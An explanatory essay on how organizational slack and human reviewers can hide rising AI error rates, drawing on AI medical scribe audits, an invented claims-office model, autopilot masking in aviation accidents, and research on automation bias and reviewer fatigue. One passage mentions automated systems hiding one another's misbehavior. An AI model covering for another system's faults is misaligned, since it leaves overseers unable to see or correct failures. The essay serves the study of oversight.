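# How organizational slack can hide accumulating failures from AI automation

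## What slack is, and the argument that it hides AI failures

Organizational slack is the people, time, money and equipment an organization has beyond what its normal work needs. Slack lets hospitals, airlines and banks get through errors, surges and breakdowns without much visible damage. One worry about AI in ordinary workplaces is that slack can also hide a growing number of AI failures. Staff fix the software's mistakes, managers see good results, and nobody notices how much fixing is going on until too few people or hours are left to do it.

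Medical note-taking is a small example of people fixing AI errors. An AI scribe listens to an appointment and drafts the doctor's note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health in California used one to draft 7,545 notes, and they rated 356 of the drafts for errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reported that 18% of the rated drafts left out something the physician would have included and 11.5% contained something the software had made up. Most of the errors were mild to moderate, but 19 drafts (5.3%) had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

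If that rate held for all 7,545 notes, the software wrote about 400 such drafts in two months. This figure is rough because the physicians were volunteers rating their own visits. It's also unclear how many errors remained after the physicians' review, since the ratings covered drafts. The software's vendor had editing data for only 960 notes, and physicians left 14.9% of those unchanged. Those notes may not have needed changes, since about two-thirds of the rated drafts had nothing wrong with them.

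Newer products still make mistakes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Ontario's auditor general reported that, of 20 scribes evaluators tested on simulated appointments, nine made up information and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed (Canadian Healthcare Technology, *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes*, 2026). The standard reassurance is that a doctor checks every note, and Doctors Manitoba, a Canadian physicians' association, reminds its members that it is their duty to review and correct the drafts.

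### Where the idea of slack comes from

*Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning* (Suzuki, 2013) points out that even very successful organizations keep some slack, although in conventional economic theory a firm at equilibrium has none. In the classic account, published in 1963, Richard Cyert and James March saw a firm as a coalition of people with competing interests. They defined slack as the difference between the resources the firm has and "the payments required to maintain the coalition". Friedberg, in *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*, reads this as a theory of partly hidden reserves, which give people some room to escape management's constraints. In 1981, L. J. Bourgeois defined slack more favorably, as a "cushion of actual or potential resources" that lets an organization adapt to pressure from inside or outside.

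In *Slack in the infrastructure of intensive care units*, Marczyk, Saurin and colleagues (2023) applied Bourgeois's version of the concept to a Brazilian hospital during the pandemic. They found 27 instances of slack in four kinds of infrastructure and quantified it where they could. By their measure, a patient room of 19 square metres has 90% slack if regulations require 10.

Three kinds of slack matter most for AI. Redundancy is a second component or check that can do the job if the first fails. Brazilian hospitals, for instance, must have emergency power that restarts intensive-care ventilators within 15 seconds and lasts at least 24 hours. A second AI model that reviews the first's output is another example. A human backstop is a person or team that catches, corrects or takes over what an automated system gets wrong, like the physician reading the draft. Spare capacity is the gap between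 the work a team or system can handle and the work it receives.

In practice these overlap. A physician can reliably catch errors in a note only with a few spare minutes to read it properly. Organization theorists would call those minutes absorbed slack because, unlike cash in the bank, they are an extra cost built into operations, as surplus inventory and support staff are. So the time that keeps a wrong drug out of a patient's record can look just like inefficiency in a budget.

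### Latent failures and active errors

The psychologist James Reason divided errors into active and latent ones. Active errors occur where a person meets the system, and people usually notice them quickly. *Active Error (or Active Failure)*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), lists pushing the wrong button and ignoring a warning light as examples. A latent error, or latent failure, is a fault in a system, typically in its design or organization, that has not yet caused visible harm. In the example from AHRQ's *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)*, a nurse who misprograms an infusion pump makes an active error. The latent error is the hospital's decision to use several different types of pump, which makes that mistake more likely.

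Reason pictured an organization's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep moving and changing size. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices briefly line up. Cook (1998) likewise argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems in general are "heavily and successfully defended", and that catastrophe takes several failures at once. A hole in one slice can therefore remain for years without consequence, so a clean safety record is fairly weak evidence about the state of any single defence.

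The invented aspirin instruction is closest to an active error. The latent failure is the arrangement around it, in which software makes such mistakes at some steady rate and the patient's safety depends on a busy person reading closely. An error that gets past every check can then become a latent fault itself. Klang (2026) argues that small mistakes in signed notes can compound as people and other AI tools copy, summarize and code those notes. Klang's argument is about what to measure, and the mechanism is so far more plausible than documented.

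### Degrading instead of stopping

When a server crashes, staff switch to the backup and someone logs an incident, so everyone knows the organization is relying on its reserves. AI systems have outages too, but they can also fail without prompting any such response. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, calls this silent degradation, in which the system keeps returning answers on time and in the expected format, but more of them are wrong. This can happen because the cases it receives have changed or an outside supplier has altered the underlying model.

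Shelby's hypothetical example is a bank's credit-scoring model. The bank begins serving a new group of customers, and the model's scores fit them less and less well. But the model still scores every application within its time limit, and every availability monitor shows normal operation. UK regulators require banks to set their own limits on how much disruption an important service can tolerate, but a limit measured in hours of downtime is never reached here because there is no downtime. To catch the problem, the bank would have to monitor the mix of applicants and compare the scores with what borrowers later did. Distributed-systems engineers call a similar condition grey failure, where a component is neither fully working nor fully broken. Shelby thinks AI makes grey failure the normal case, but the paper has no data on how common the problem is.

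The scribe audit shows that a wrong note can look presentable, so readers can infer very little from a note's format about whether its content is true. Two of the three products that Fox and colleagues tested wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one of these consultations, the clinician said aloud that an examination was impossible, but the note still included a section describing the patient's rash. The audit doesn't show whether the scribes were getting worse, because it compared products and did not follow any of them over time.

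### The argument in five premises

1. Deployed AI produces a growing error load, or it wears down the organization's own abilities. The error load is the number of errors the system makes in a period, counted before anyone corrects them, so it can grow even while the system improves. Doctors Manitoba's survey found that about 20% of physicians routinely use AI scribes, up from 6% two years earlier. If each of them uses the tool as much as the early adopters did, errors per note would have to fall by about 70% just to keep the load level. On the second half of the premise, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that AI systems can weaken the people and institutions that would have caught the errors, though theirs is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how often this happens. The premise would be wrong for any organization where the error load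 stays flat as use spreads and staff can still do the work unaided as well as before.

2. Slack absorbs the effects. People correct the errors, a second check stops them, or a team works through the extra load in time it had to spare. If this were false, nearly every error would reach a patient, customer or live system, and removing the reviewers would let no more of them through.

3. Absorption removes the signs that managers watch. Complaints, incident reports and the quality of finished work all reflect what is left after correction. There's a gap here that the argument has to fill. Reviewers who fix nine errors in ten make the signal ten times smaller, but if the AI's errors double, the ones that get through double as well. So either the leftovers must be too few for anyone to spot the trend, or reviewers must work harder as errors rise. Managers who track the correcting itself would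 also escape the problem. UC Davis Health planned to do this, by watching for changes in how many notes physicians edit heavily or not at all. Widespread monitoring of that kind, if managers acted on it, would be strong evidence against the premise. (In the pilot, technical trouble left the hospital with note-level editing figures for about one note in eight.)

4. Managers who are unaware of the trend do not replenish the slack, and may cut it. Cyert and March described a mechanism that fits. Firms look for solutions when performance drops below target, slack keeps performance close to target, and so firms with more slack search less hard. They had business performance in mind, and the extension to safety is an inference. A series of cuts that each look reasonable would be a case of what safety researchers call drift. There is a little anecdotal support from AI workplaces: Neely (2026), in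 *Invisible work of AI adoption*, summarizes workshops in which staff described spending more and more time checking AI output, while executives were considering thinning out the managers who coordinate much of that work. Organizations that hired reviewers in step with their use of AI would be counterexamples. So would managers who knew the error load and cut anyway, though that would be no comfort. The trouble would then lie in their incentives, and better measurement wouldn't fix it.

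5. Past a threshold, harm rises abruptly. The threshold is the level of load or damage beyond which harm grows much faster than before, and the sudden loss of control that can follow is known as decompensation. The observation to look for on the other side is a straight line: escaped errors that rise in proportion to the load, even when the reviewers are at full stretch.

A sudden and surprising failure needs all five. Without the threshold, harm grows slowly, and managers find out late but probably still have time to respond. If the warning signs stay visible, the failure may still be sudden, but people can see it coming. Someone could accept that staff are covering for a lot of AI errors, which the scribe pilot makes quite believable, and still doubt the rest.

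### Two claims that sound similar

The argument that slack hides AI failures is separate from the older complaint that slack is wasteful. Suzuki describes how agency theorists, who study conflicts between managers and shareholders, make that complaint. They argue that slack pays for nice offices and unrelated acquisitions, and that budgets and audits are poor at controlling it. Behavioural theorists answer that slack pays for experiments and cushions shocks. Bradley et al. (2010), in *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing ‘Tough’ Environments*, note that researchers have partly reconciled the mixed results with a curved relationship between slack and performance. Many of these studies measure profit or innovation, so they are little help in deciding how many people should check an AI's work. *Cut them some slack* found that, in hospitals, the same type of slack affected the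 workforce differently depending on conditions outside the organization.

Slack can hide waste as well as danger. Marczyk and colleagues cite a hospital ward that needed two automated medicine cabinets because demand was uneven through the day. Once staff had evened out the demand, one cabinet was unnecessary. The order mattered, because if the ward had removed the cabinet first, late medicines would have exposed the uneven demand. The argument that slack hides failures is therefore no reason to cut slack while it is still absorbing errors. If anything, it supports Saurin's warning in *Removing Waste While Preserving Slack* that efficiency drives can use up slack that complex work needs.

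The masking argument is also easy to confuse with the claim that AI is unreliable. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, reports the view of Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering, that the effort of checking AI output is cancelling out its productivity gains. If so, a company could notice the problem and act on it, perhaps by dropping the tool. The masking argument is about costs and errors that don't show up in the figures. It applies best to systems that work fairly well, since, as Kasneci and Kasneci observe, organizations rarely adopt something on a large scale if it looks broken.

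The argument could still apply to an AI system that made mistakes less often than the people it replaced, if it did far more work or if the staff behind it lost their practice. It is also hard to say how unreliable a system is. Fox and colleagues found that between 28% and 97% of a sample of their notes contained a failure, depending on the standard the reviewers applied. They also cite a vendor's study that found made-up content in 31% of its AI notes and in 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same appointments.

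## How corrected errors disappear from the results

When a clerk repairs an AI system's mistake, the customer has nothing to complain about and the manager has one less reason to worry. This side effect is called masking, which means that a failure's visible signs weaken or disappear because something else compensates for the failure. A clerk who repairs the mistake and also reports it to the manager has absorbed the harm without masking the failure.

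How much masking occurs depends on how the correcting works. An invented insurance office makes the difference easy to calculate.

### A claims office with two possible desks

An AI handles 10,000 insurance claims a week. At first it gets 2% of them wrong. Its error rate then rises steadily to 6% over 40 weeks, perhaps because the mix of claims is changing. So the error load starts at 200 a week, grows by ten every week and ends at 600. Behind the AI is a correction desk whose staff can find and repair 500 errors a week. Below that limit they repair everything, and above it the excess gets through:

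escaped errors = max(0, error load − 500)

In this example of limited-capacity absorption, the desk's utilization (its workload divided by its capacity) rises from 40% to 100% over the first 30 weeks. No errors escape until the load reaches the desk's capacity of 500 in week 30. By week 40, the desk is letting through 100 errors a week.

Now suppose the office has a different desk, whose staff catch 95% of the errors however many there are. This is fixed-share absorption. The other 5% escape, so when the total number of errors triples, escaped errors rise from 10 a week to 30.

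| Week | AI errors | Utilization of the limited desk | Errors escaping the limited desk | Errors escaping the 95% desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 40% | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 300 | 60% | 0 | 15 |
| 20 | 400 | 80% | 0 | 20 |
| 30 | 500 | 100% | 0 | 25 |
| 40 | 600 | 120% | 100 | 30 |

If one in ten escaped errors draws a complaint, managers with the 95% desk see complaints rise from about one a week to three. Managers with the limited desk see no complaints for 30 weeks, then see them rise to ten a week within the next ten weeks.

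### Why the warnings differ

The desk that catches 95% of errors misses one in 20, so complaints still triple when the AI's errors triple. The desk with limited capacity can correct up to 500 errors, which is enough to catch all of them for 30 weeks. During that time, complaints show no trend, even as the AI's errors increase.

A rise from one complaint a week to three is still easy to miss. If complaints arrive at random, about one week in 12 at the start would bring three or more, and about one week in five at the end would bring one or none. But totals over successive ten-week periods would be about 13, 18, 23 and 28, and a patient manager could well notice that increase. The desk that catches 95% of errors therefore makes the trend harder to see but doesn't hide it completely.

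The 95% desk gives this warning but lets through more errors over the 40 weeks, about 810 against 550 for the limited desk. From week 33 onward, however, the limited desk lets through more errors each week than the 95% desk, and if the AI kept getting worse at the same pace, its total would also be higher by week 43. Judged only on results over the 40 weeks, the limited desk still looks like the better safeguard, because it let through no errors for most of the period and has the lower total.

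Staff at real desks probably miss some errors and also have a limit on how many they can repair. Suppose they catch 95% of errors but can't repair more than 500 a week. Escaped errors then rise by one every two weeks until week 32, and by ten a week after that. Managers would see a slight increase before the steep one.

The catch rate may also fall before a desk is full. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a person who must divide time between reviewing an AI draft and other tasks in the queue. As congestion grows, it makes sense for that person to skip reviewing more drafts and spend less time on the rest. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites some evidence of this from research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. A similar drop in review at the claims office would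 let some errors out before week 30, which would be bad for claimants but give managers earlier notice.

Expanding the desk would hide the rising error rate for longer. If the office doubled the desk's capacity to 1,000 and the error rate kept climbing, the first error would escape after week 80 instead of week 30, and nobody outside the desk would see a trend until then. In Naito's model, doubling capacity gives an institution only 2.6 more years if its reviewing load grows by 30% a year. Naito presents the model as an uncalibrated hypothesis about patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit material. An insurer with a steady number of claims could find it easier to keep up.

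### Decompensation

David Woods and Matthieu Branlat, who study how complex systems fail, describe a more general version of what happens to the limited desk, which they call decompensation. A disturbance starts small, and some mechanism counteracts it just enough to keep the outcome near normal, so people watching the outcome see little change. As the disturbance grows, the mechanism has to compensate more, until it reaches its limit. The outcome then deteriorates quickly, and whoever takes over has to deal with a large problem they have only just discovered.

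The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automatic control in industrial plants can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects, so that the trend becomes apparent only once it is beyond control. Sudden breakdowns are easier to identify. She concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously" and should also watch for unusual movements in whatever they control.

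Woods and Branlat's example is an aircraft whose automation silently counters the effects of ice on the wings or a slow loss of engine power. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) documents a case involving an engine. On February 19, 1985, China Airlines Flight 006 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific with 274 people on board when one of its outer engines stopped responding to the throttle. About a minute and a half later, the engine flamed out.

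With thrust missing on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll that way. The standard remedy is to apply rudder, but this autopilot had no control over the rudder. It could only hold the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left, and it could turn the wheel no further than 22.9 degrees. The flight recorder shows what happened next:

- Just before the flameout, the wheel was about 7 degrees to the left, which is 31% of the autopilot's range.
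- Within half a minute of the flameout, it was at about 20 degrees, or 87%.
- About a minute after the flameout, it reached the limit. The wings had stayed within about 3.5 degrees of level the whole time.
- The aircraft then began rolling to the right. Fifty seconds after the wheel reached its limit, the bank was 23 degrees.
- Seventeen seconds later it was 64 degrees, and the captain disconnected the autopilot.

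The aircraft rolled over and fell more than 31,000 feet before the captain stabilized it. Two people were seriously hurt. The captain's first control movements probably made things worse, because the crew no longer knew which way was up.

The wheel's position in effect showed how much of the autopilot's available correction was in use, and it was in plain view. The NTSB noted that the wheel and the falling airspeed were the only signs in the cockpit that control was getting worse. But pilots did not normally include the wheel in their instrument checks, and the captain's hands weren't on it. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control".

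Masking only partly explains the accident. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine problem and failure to monitor the instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Masking removed the early warning, but once the wheel had reached its limit, the attitude indicator showed a growing right bank for about 50 seconds before the distracted captain took over. The same engine had also lost thrust on two flights earlier that week, and those crews restarted it and flew on safely.

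A deadlier case, involving ice, occurred in January 1997 as Comair Flight 3272 approached Detroit. The NTSB's *Comair Findings* describe a thin, rough layer of ice that the pilots may have been unable to see. Because the autopilot was flying, they also might not have noticed the aircraft's performance gradually deteriorating. Flying by hand, they would probably have felt that the wheel needed more and more force. The FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT* summary recounts that the autopilot disconnected automatically, the crew lost control and all 29 people on board died. The NTSB mainly blamed regulators' poor standards for flight in ice, so masking was again one factor among several. But it also concluded that pilots need to switch off the autopilot in icing conditions so that they can feel how ice is affecting the aircraft.

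A plane that runs out of control range can roll faster and faster, but when the limited desk at the claims office fills up, its staff keep repairing 500 errors a week and only the excess escapes. In week 40 they still catch 83% of the errors. This puts a bend in the office's graph, but the office would collapse only if the overload damaged the desk itself, for example through a growing queue or a rush that causes new mistakes.

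### When people do the compensating

On both flights, a machine's corrections hid a fault from people. With AI in the workplace, people usually correct the machine's errors, and their corrections hide those errors from their managers. This arrangement is common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI agent systems, which found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

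The reversal matters because people can speak up. An autopilot near its limit gives no warning unless someone has designed one, but a clerk whose workload has doubled knows it and can say so. For masking to last in an office, word of the extra work must not reach the manager. Masking is therefore less automatic in an office than in aviation, which is a good reason to doubt that slack always hides failures.

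But the strain can be harder to see in an office than in a cockpit. The autopilot's effort showed up in the position of one wheel, while an office's effort is spread over many people. If ten clerks share the work in the claims office, each repairs 20 errors in the first week and one more each week after that. By week 30, each clerk is repairing about 50, but no week has been much worse than the one before.

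Flight 006 went from flameout to the limit in a minute, whereas the claims office takes 30 weeks, which is long enough for a budget review. Suppose that in week 15 a manager sees that no errors are escaping and cuts the desk's capacity from 500 errors a week to 400. The cut looks harmless because the desk is repairing only 350 a week, but the desk will now be full in week 20 instead of week 30.

Companies that replace the clerks with a second AI would face a problem similar to the one in the cockpit. In a talk on misbehaving AI agents, Woods (2025) cited findings that automated systems can hide one another's misbehavior. When one system compensates for another, the aircraft can end up in an unusual state that is even harder for the crew to recover from.

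### Every correction is also a possible record

A good objection to the masking argument is that slack can also reveal failures, because people who repair errors can count them. If the claims desk logs its repairs, the office can see them rise from 200 a week at the start to 300 by week 10 and 400 by week 20, without any statistical analysis. Without the desk, the office would have a weaker signal, since 200 escaped errors would produce only about 20 complaints.

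*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes software that lets clinicians agree or disagree with each AI reading of a medical image and enter a corrected label. A negative rating opens a short questionnaire about the reason. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, proposes that senior clinicians and safety teams regularly look for clusters of cases where staff overrode the AI. It also suggests tracking how long staff take to process the AI's output.

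Measuring the human effort spent on review can reveal differences between AI systems that the final results don't show. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two systems that both reached a reliability target of 76% with human help. One needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%, so the first took about a third more reviewing to reach the same reliability. Their accuracy without help didn't show this gap either, as it differed by only 0.3 points.

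The objection is right about what a log could do, but logs have weaknesses of their own. The simplest is that staff often fix small things without recording them. A log also contains only the errors that the checker recognized. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, discuss AI judges, which are models that grade another model's output. They cite a test of eight judge designs on medical notes. The judges were good at detecting content that someone had added or altered, but when a fact was missing they did little better than chance. A log of such a judge's catches would show plenty of inventions and very few omissions, even if omissions were the bigger problem. (In the UC Davis pilot, omissions were the more common error.)

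Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians also review a random sample of the cases the judge did not flag. The advice is sound, but following it takes a lot of work when escaped errors are rare. In the claims office, an audit of 1,000 claims that had already passed the 95% desk would find about one error at the start and three in week 40.

The limited desk's log climbs to 500 repairs in week 30 and then stays there, because the staff can't do any more. Errors then start reaching customers, but a manager who looks at the log in week 40 sees ten weeks of stability and might conclude that the AI has stopped getting worse. Naito makes the general point that institutions respond only to the errors they detect, so when overload lowers the catch rate, their information gets worse just as undetected errors increase.

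A falling count of corrections is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the AI has improved or that tired reviewers have begun to approve work without checking it properly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the second condition oversight saturation, in which repeated requests for approval wear down reviewers' attention until they approve by reflex. This can go on long before any particular failure gets past them, and during that time the falling count would look like improvement.

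In medicine, the staff's response can also distort the evidence of whether the AI was right. If a model predicts that a patient is at high risk of a complication, clinicians are likely to give preventive treatment. If the treatment works, the prediction looks like a false alarm. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that statisticians can still monitor such a model properly under certain conditions. Its simulations also examined how clinicians who trust a model too much may delay the discovery that it has got worse.

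One way around these difficulties is to measure something that the staff's corrections cannot affect, such as the data going into the AI. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a case at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organization that uses a model to identify chronic patients at risk of hospitalization. Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in the recorded values of one blood test, LDH. A similar shift in a more important input could have affected the risk scores, so the system provided a warning before any obvious harm. Monitoring the inputs would not have helped if they had stayed the same and the model had simply made poor predictions.

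An accurate record helps only if someone understands it. Bainbridge observed that plant operators who have to keep a log can write down the numbers without noticing what they are. Crews had recorded the two earlier losses of thrust on Flight 006's aircraft, so mechanics knew which engine was faulty but not why. They inspected it and replaced parts, and it ran normally on the ground afterwards. Investigators found the cause only after the accident. About four thousandths of an inch of wear in the fuel control had reduced the engine's fuel supply during acceleration.

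### When masking occurs

Correcting errors masks them only when nobody counts the corrections, when the counts don't reach anyone who could act on them, or when nobody compares the counts with the desk's capacity.

The comparison with capacity is probably the easiest to overlook, because a count of corrections can look like good news. A desk that fixes 450 errors in a week is productive in a sense, but it is also close to its limit if its staff can fix at most 500. Flight 006 had the equivalent problem. The angle of the wheel was visible, but it was alarming only to someone who remembered that the autopilot could turn it no further than 22.9 degrees.

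A real team's capacity is harder to estimate than an autopilot's, since people can speed up for a while by checking less carefully. But a rough estimate would often be enough. By week 10, the claims office's log shows 300 repairs a week, and the number has been growing by ten each week. A manager who knows that the desk can handle about 500 can work out that there are about 20 weeks left to fix the AI or hire more clerks before the desk is full.

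## People who catch the machine's mistakes

A manager can work out how many weeks the claims desk has left only if the clerks record the mistakes they fix. Hospital research that long predates generative AI suggests that people who fix problems at work mostly don't report them.

For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for a total of 239 hours. They saw 194 failures, about one every hour and a quarter. Of these, 28 were errors, such as a nurse forgetting to give a patient any medication for a whole shift. The other 166 were "problems", which usually meant that supplies, equipment or information the nurse needed were missing or wrong.

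For 93% of the problems, the nurse did what was needed to continue the patient's care and told nobody. One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit. Her patients got clean beds, but whoever was responsible for the linen didn't learn of the shortage, and the other unit was now short of several sets. Tucker and Edmondson counted any attempt to draw attention to a problem as doing more than this. Even by that lenient standard, a manager who relied on such reports would have heard of only about 12 of the 166 problems.

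The nurses had good reasons to work around failures instead of reporting them. Coping with failures already took 33 minutes of an average eight-hour shift, and reporting them would have taken more time away from patients. Asking a friendly colleague for help also spared them an awkward conversation with a physician or manager. In interviews, seven of nine nurses said they found it gratifying to get around an obstacle.

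Most of these hospitals had a reputation for excellent nursing, so ordinary ones probably wouldn't do much better. But none of the failures involved AI, so the 93% figure is not an estimate of the share of AI errors that go unreported. The comparison is closest when fixing an error takes less time than reporting it. A doctor can delete an invented symptom from a note in a couple of seconds and has little reason to mention it to anyone. The comparison is weaker for programmers, who usually reject an AI's code in a system that keeps a record.

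### How workarounds end up as "human error"

Unreported fixes are one part of a longer sequence that Woods and another safety researcher, Sidney Dekker, described in 2000. It starts when an organization brings powerful but opaque technology into complex work. In November 2026 John Allspaw (2026), in *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, applied it to generative AI. The steps are roughly these:

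1. The technology gives people new capabilities.
2. Expectations rise, so people use it, and it brings new complications.
3. Staff invent workarounds to cope with the complications and meet the expectations.
4. The designers anticipated neither the complications nor the workarounds.
5. Eventually something happens that the workarounds can't handle.
6. The workarounds had made the system look healthy from a distance, so people looking back blame the failure on human error.

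One of Allspaw's examples is a team of programmers whose AI writes plausible code with subtle faults. The programmers develop their own rules, such as never letting the AI change anything to do with logins. They keep these rules in their heads and personal settings, where the company can't see them. As the volume of code grows, they begin to skim it. Then a security hole gets through, and someone who doesn't do this work concludes that the developer should have caught it in review.

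In another example, staff edit customer messages that an AI has drafted. After a long period without problems, they edit more lightly and their checklists get shorter, until a message goes out with a promise the company can't keep.

Allspaw says he constructed these cases to see whether the pattern could plausibly fit. They are illustrations, so they can't show how often a workplace reaches the sixth step. The original sequence is better supported. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, presents it as a summary of observational studies and points to cockpit automation, health care and other fields. This summary supports the idea that workarounds are common and hard to see from outside, but it doesn't give a failure rate either.

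Woods connects the sequence to what he calls the law of stretched systems, which holds that organizations use any improvement to demand more work at a faster pace. He quotes a review of the Gulf War which found that when equipment was designed to ease the burden on its operators, commanders instead used it to ask more of them. The law is a recurring pattern rather than a strict rule. People could use the time that AI saves to check its work, but if the pattern holds, they will spend most of it producing more output, which also needs checking.

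### Watching for rare errors

Even a person with time to check may not check well. Bainbridge noticed in 1983 that automation leaves people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concluded that monitoring would require automatic alarms, and then asked who would notice if the alarms stopped working.

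Another irony is that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its work. If the computer decides faster than a person can and uses more information, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

Psychologists have since studied a closely related problem, the low-prevalence effect, in which people searching for a target miss a larger share of cases when the target is rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of this in trained radiologists, airport security staff and drivers watching for hazards, and notes that researchers have found the effect hard to reduce. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that the target is present well under 1% of the time in cancer screening and baggage checks.

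An early explanation for why people miss rare targets was that those who seldom find anything become readier to answer that nothing is there. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues instead that their attention drifts. A reviewer who has become too ready to approve may respond to a reminder of an error's consequences, while one whose mind has wandered may need a shorter shift.

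Applied to AI, this means that part of the benefit of a better system could disappear in the checking. If an AI gets 10% of cases wrong and its reviewers catch 90% of the errors, 1% of cases end up wrong. If the AI improves until it gets only 2% wrong, but bored reviewers now catch half, 1% of cases still end up wrong. (These numbers are invented.)

Even reviewers who aren't bored could let more errors through after the AI improves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a reviewer who checks a draft only when checking is worth the time. In its example, looking up every line of a short financial brief takes 27 minutes, and an error that gets through wastes ten hours. Checking everything therefore saves time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error. At an error rate of 6%, an unchecked brief wastes 36 minutes on average, so the reviewer spends the 27 minutes and, if the lookups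 are reliable, finds the errors. If the AI improves and the rate falls to 4%, the average falls to 24 minutes, so the reviewer stops checking everything and may miss errors that a full check would have found.

The office is still better off on average, since it now loses 24 minutes a brief instead of spending 27. The danger is that the error rate might rise again after everyone has sensibly stopped checking. *Counting the Bandages* tested some of its predictions on an AI reviewer, which checked more when the experimenter told it that errors were more common, though not in the pattern the paper's model predicted. Because the reviewer was an AI, the test provides no direct evidence about people.

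Many current AI systems also make too many mistakes for the low-prevalence research to apply neatly. The audit of medical scribes found a failure in nearly a third of notes, often enough to keep a doctor alert. The research applies better to dangerous errors, which are much rarer than minor ones. A doctor who keeps finding clumsy phrasing may feel vigilant but still not expect a note to list the wrong drug.

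### Trusting the advice

Human review can work very well. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a reviewer who has just read the machine's answer is susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it.

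The effect can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The researchers chose a suggested category for each image, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

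| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers beat the least experienced by less than three percentage points when the advice was right, and by almost 26 when it was wrong. So a department that replaced its senior radiologists with junior ones would notice hardly any difference as long as the AI was right. The experiment doesn't show how large the gap would be in practice, since the AI was simulated and no patient was at risk.

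Over-trust may be weaker than such results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that resembled their real work. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the general public (3.9% against 9.0%). The mammogram study doesn't fit this pattern well, because its participants were experts doing a familiar task, and even the most experienced got over half the images wrong when the advice was wrong.

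Effort seems to matter as well as expertise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. If that carries over to offices, people will correct errors least often when the fix takes longest, and probably when they are busiest.

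Newer experiments have studied people who supervise AI agents, which carry out a series of steps instead of giving a single answer. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained silent defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but they didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot, so a manager would learn very little by asking such reviewers how sure they were.

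Better displays may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people missed small but important errors when reading a long log of an agent's steps. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

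People who notice an error also don't always fix it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two. But they revised only 21% of the wrong ratings, hardly more than the 17% of correct ratings they revised. Teaching quality is a matter of opinion, so a clerk comparing a claim with a policy should do better. Still, these results suggest that the 95% catch rate of the invented desk is optimistic.

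### Losing practice

Bainbridge was also concerned that operators would be poorly prepared to take over. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like an inexperienced one. Operators also find it harder to recall the knowledge they need to diagnose a fault if they seldom use it. Yet they take over mainly when something has gone wrong, when the job demands more skill than usual.

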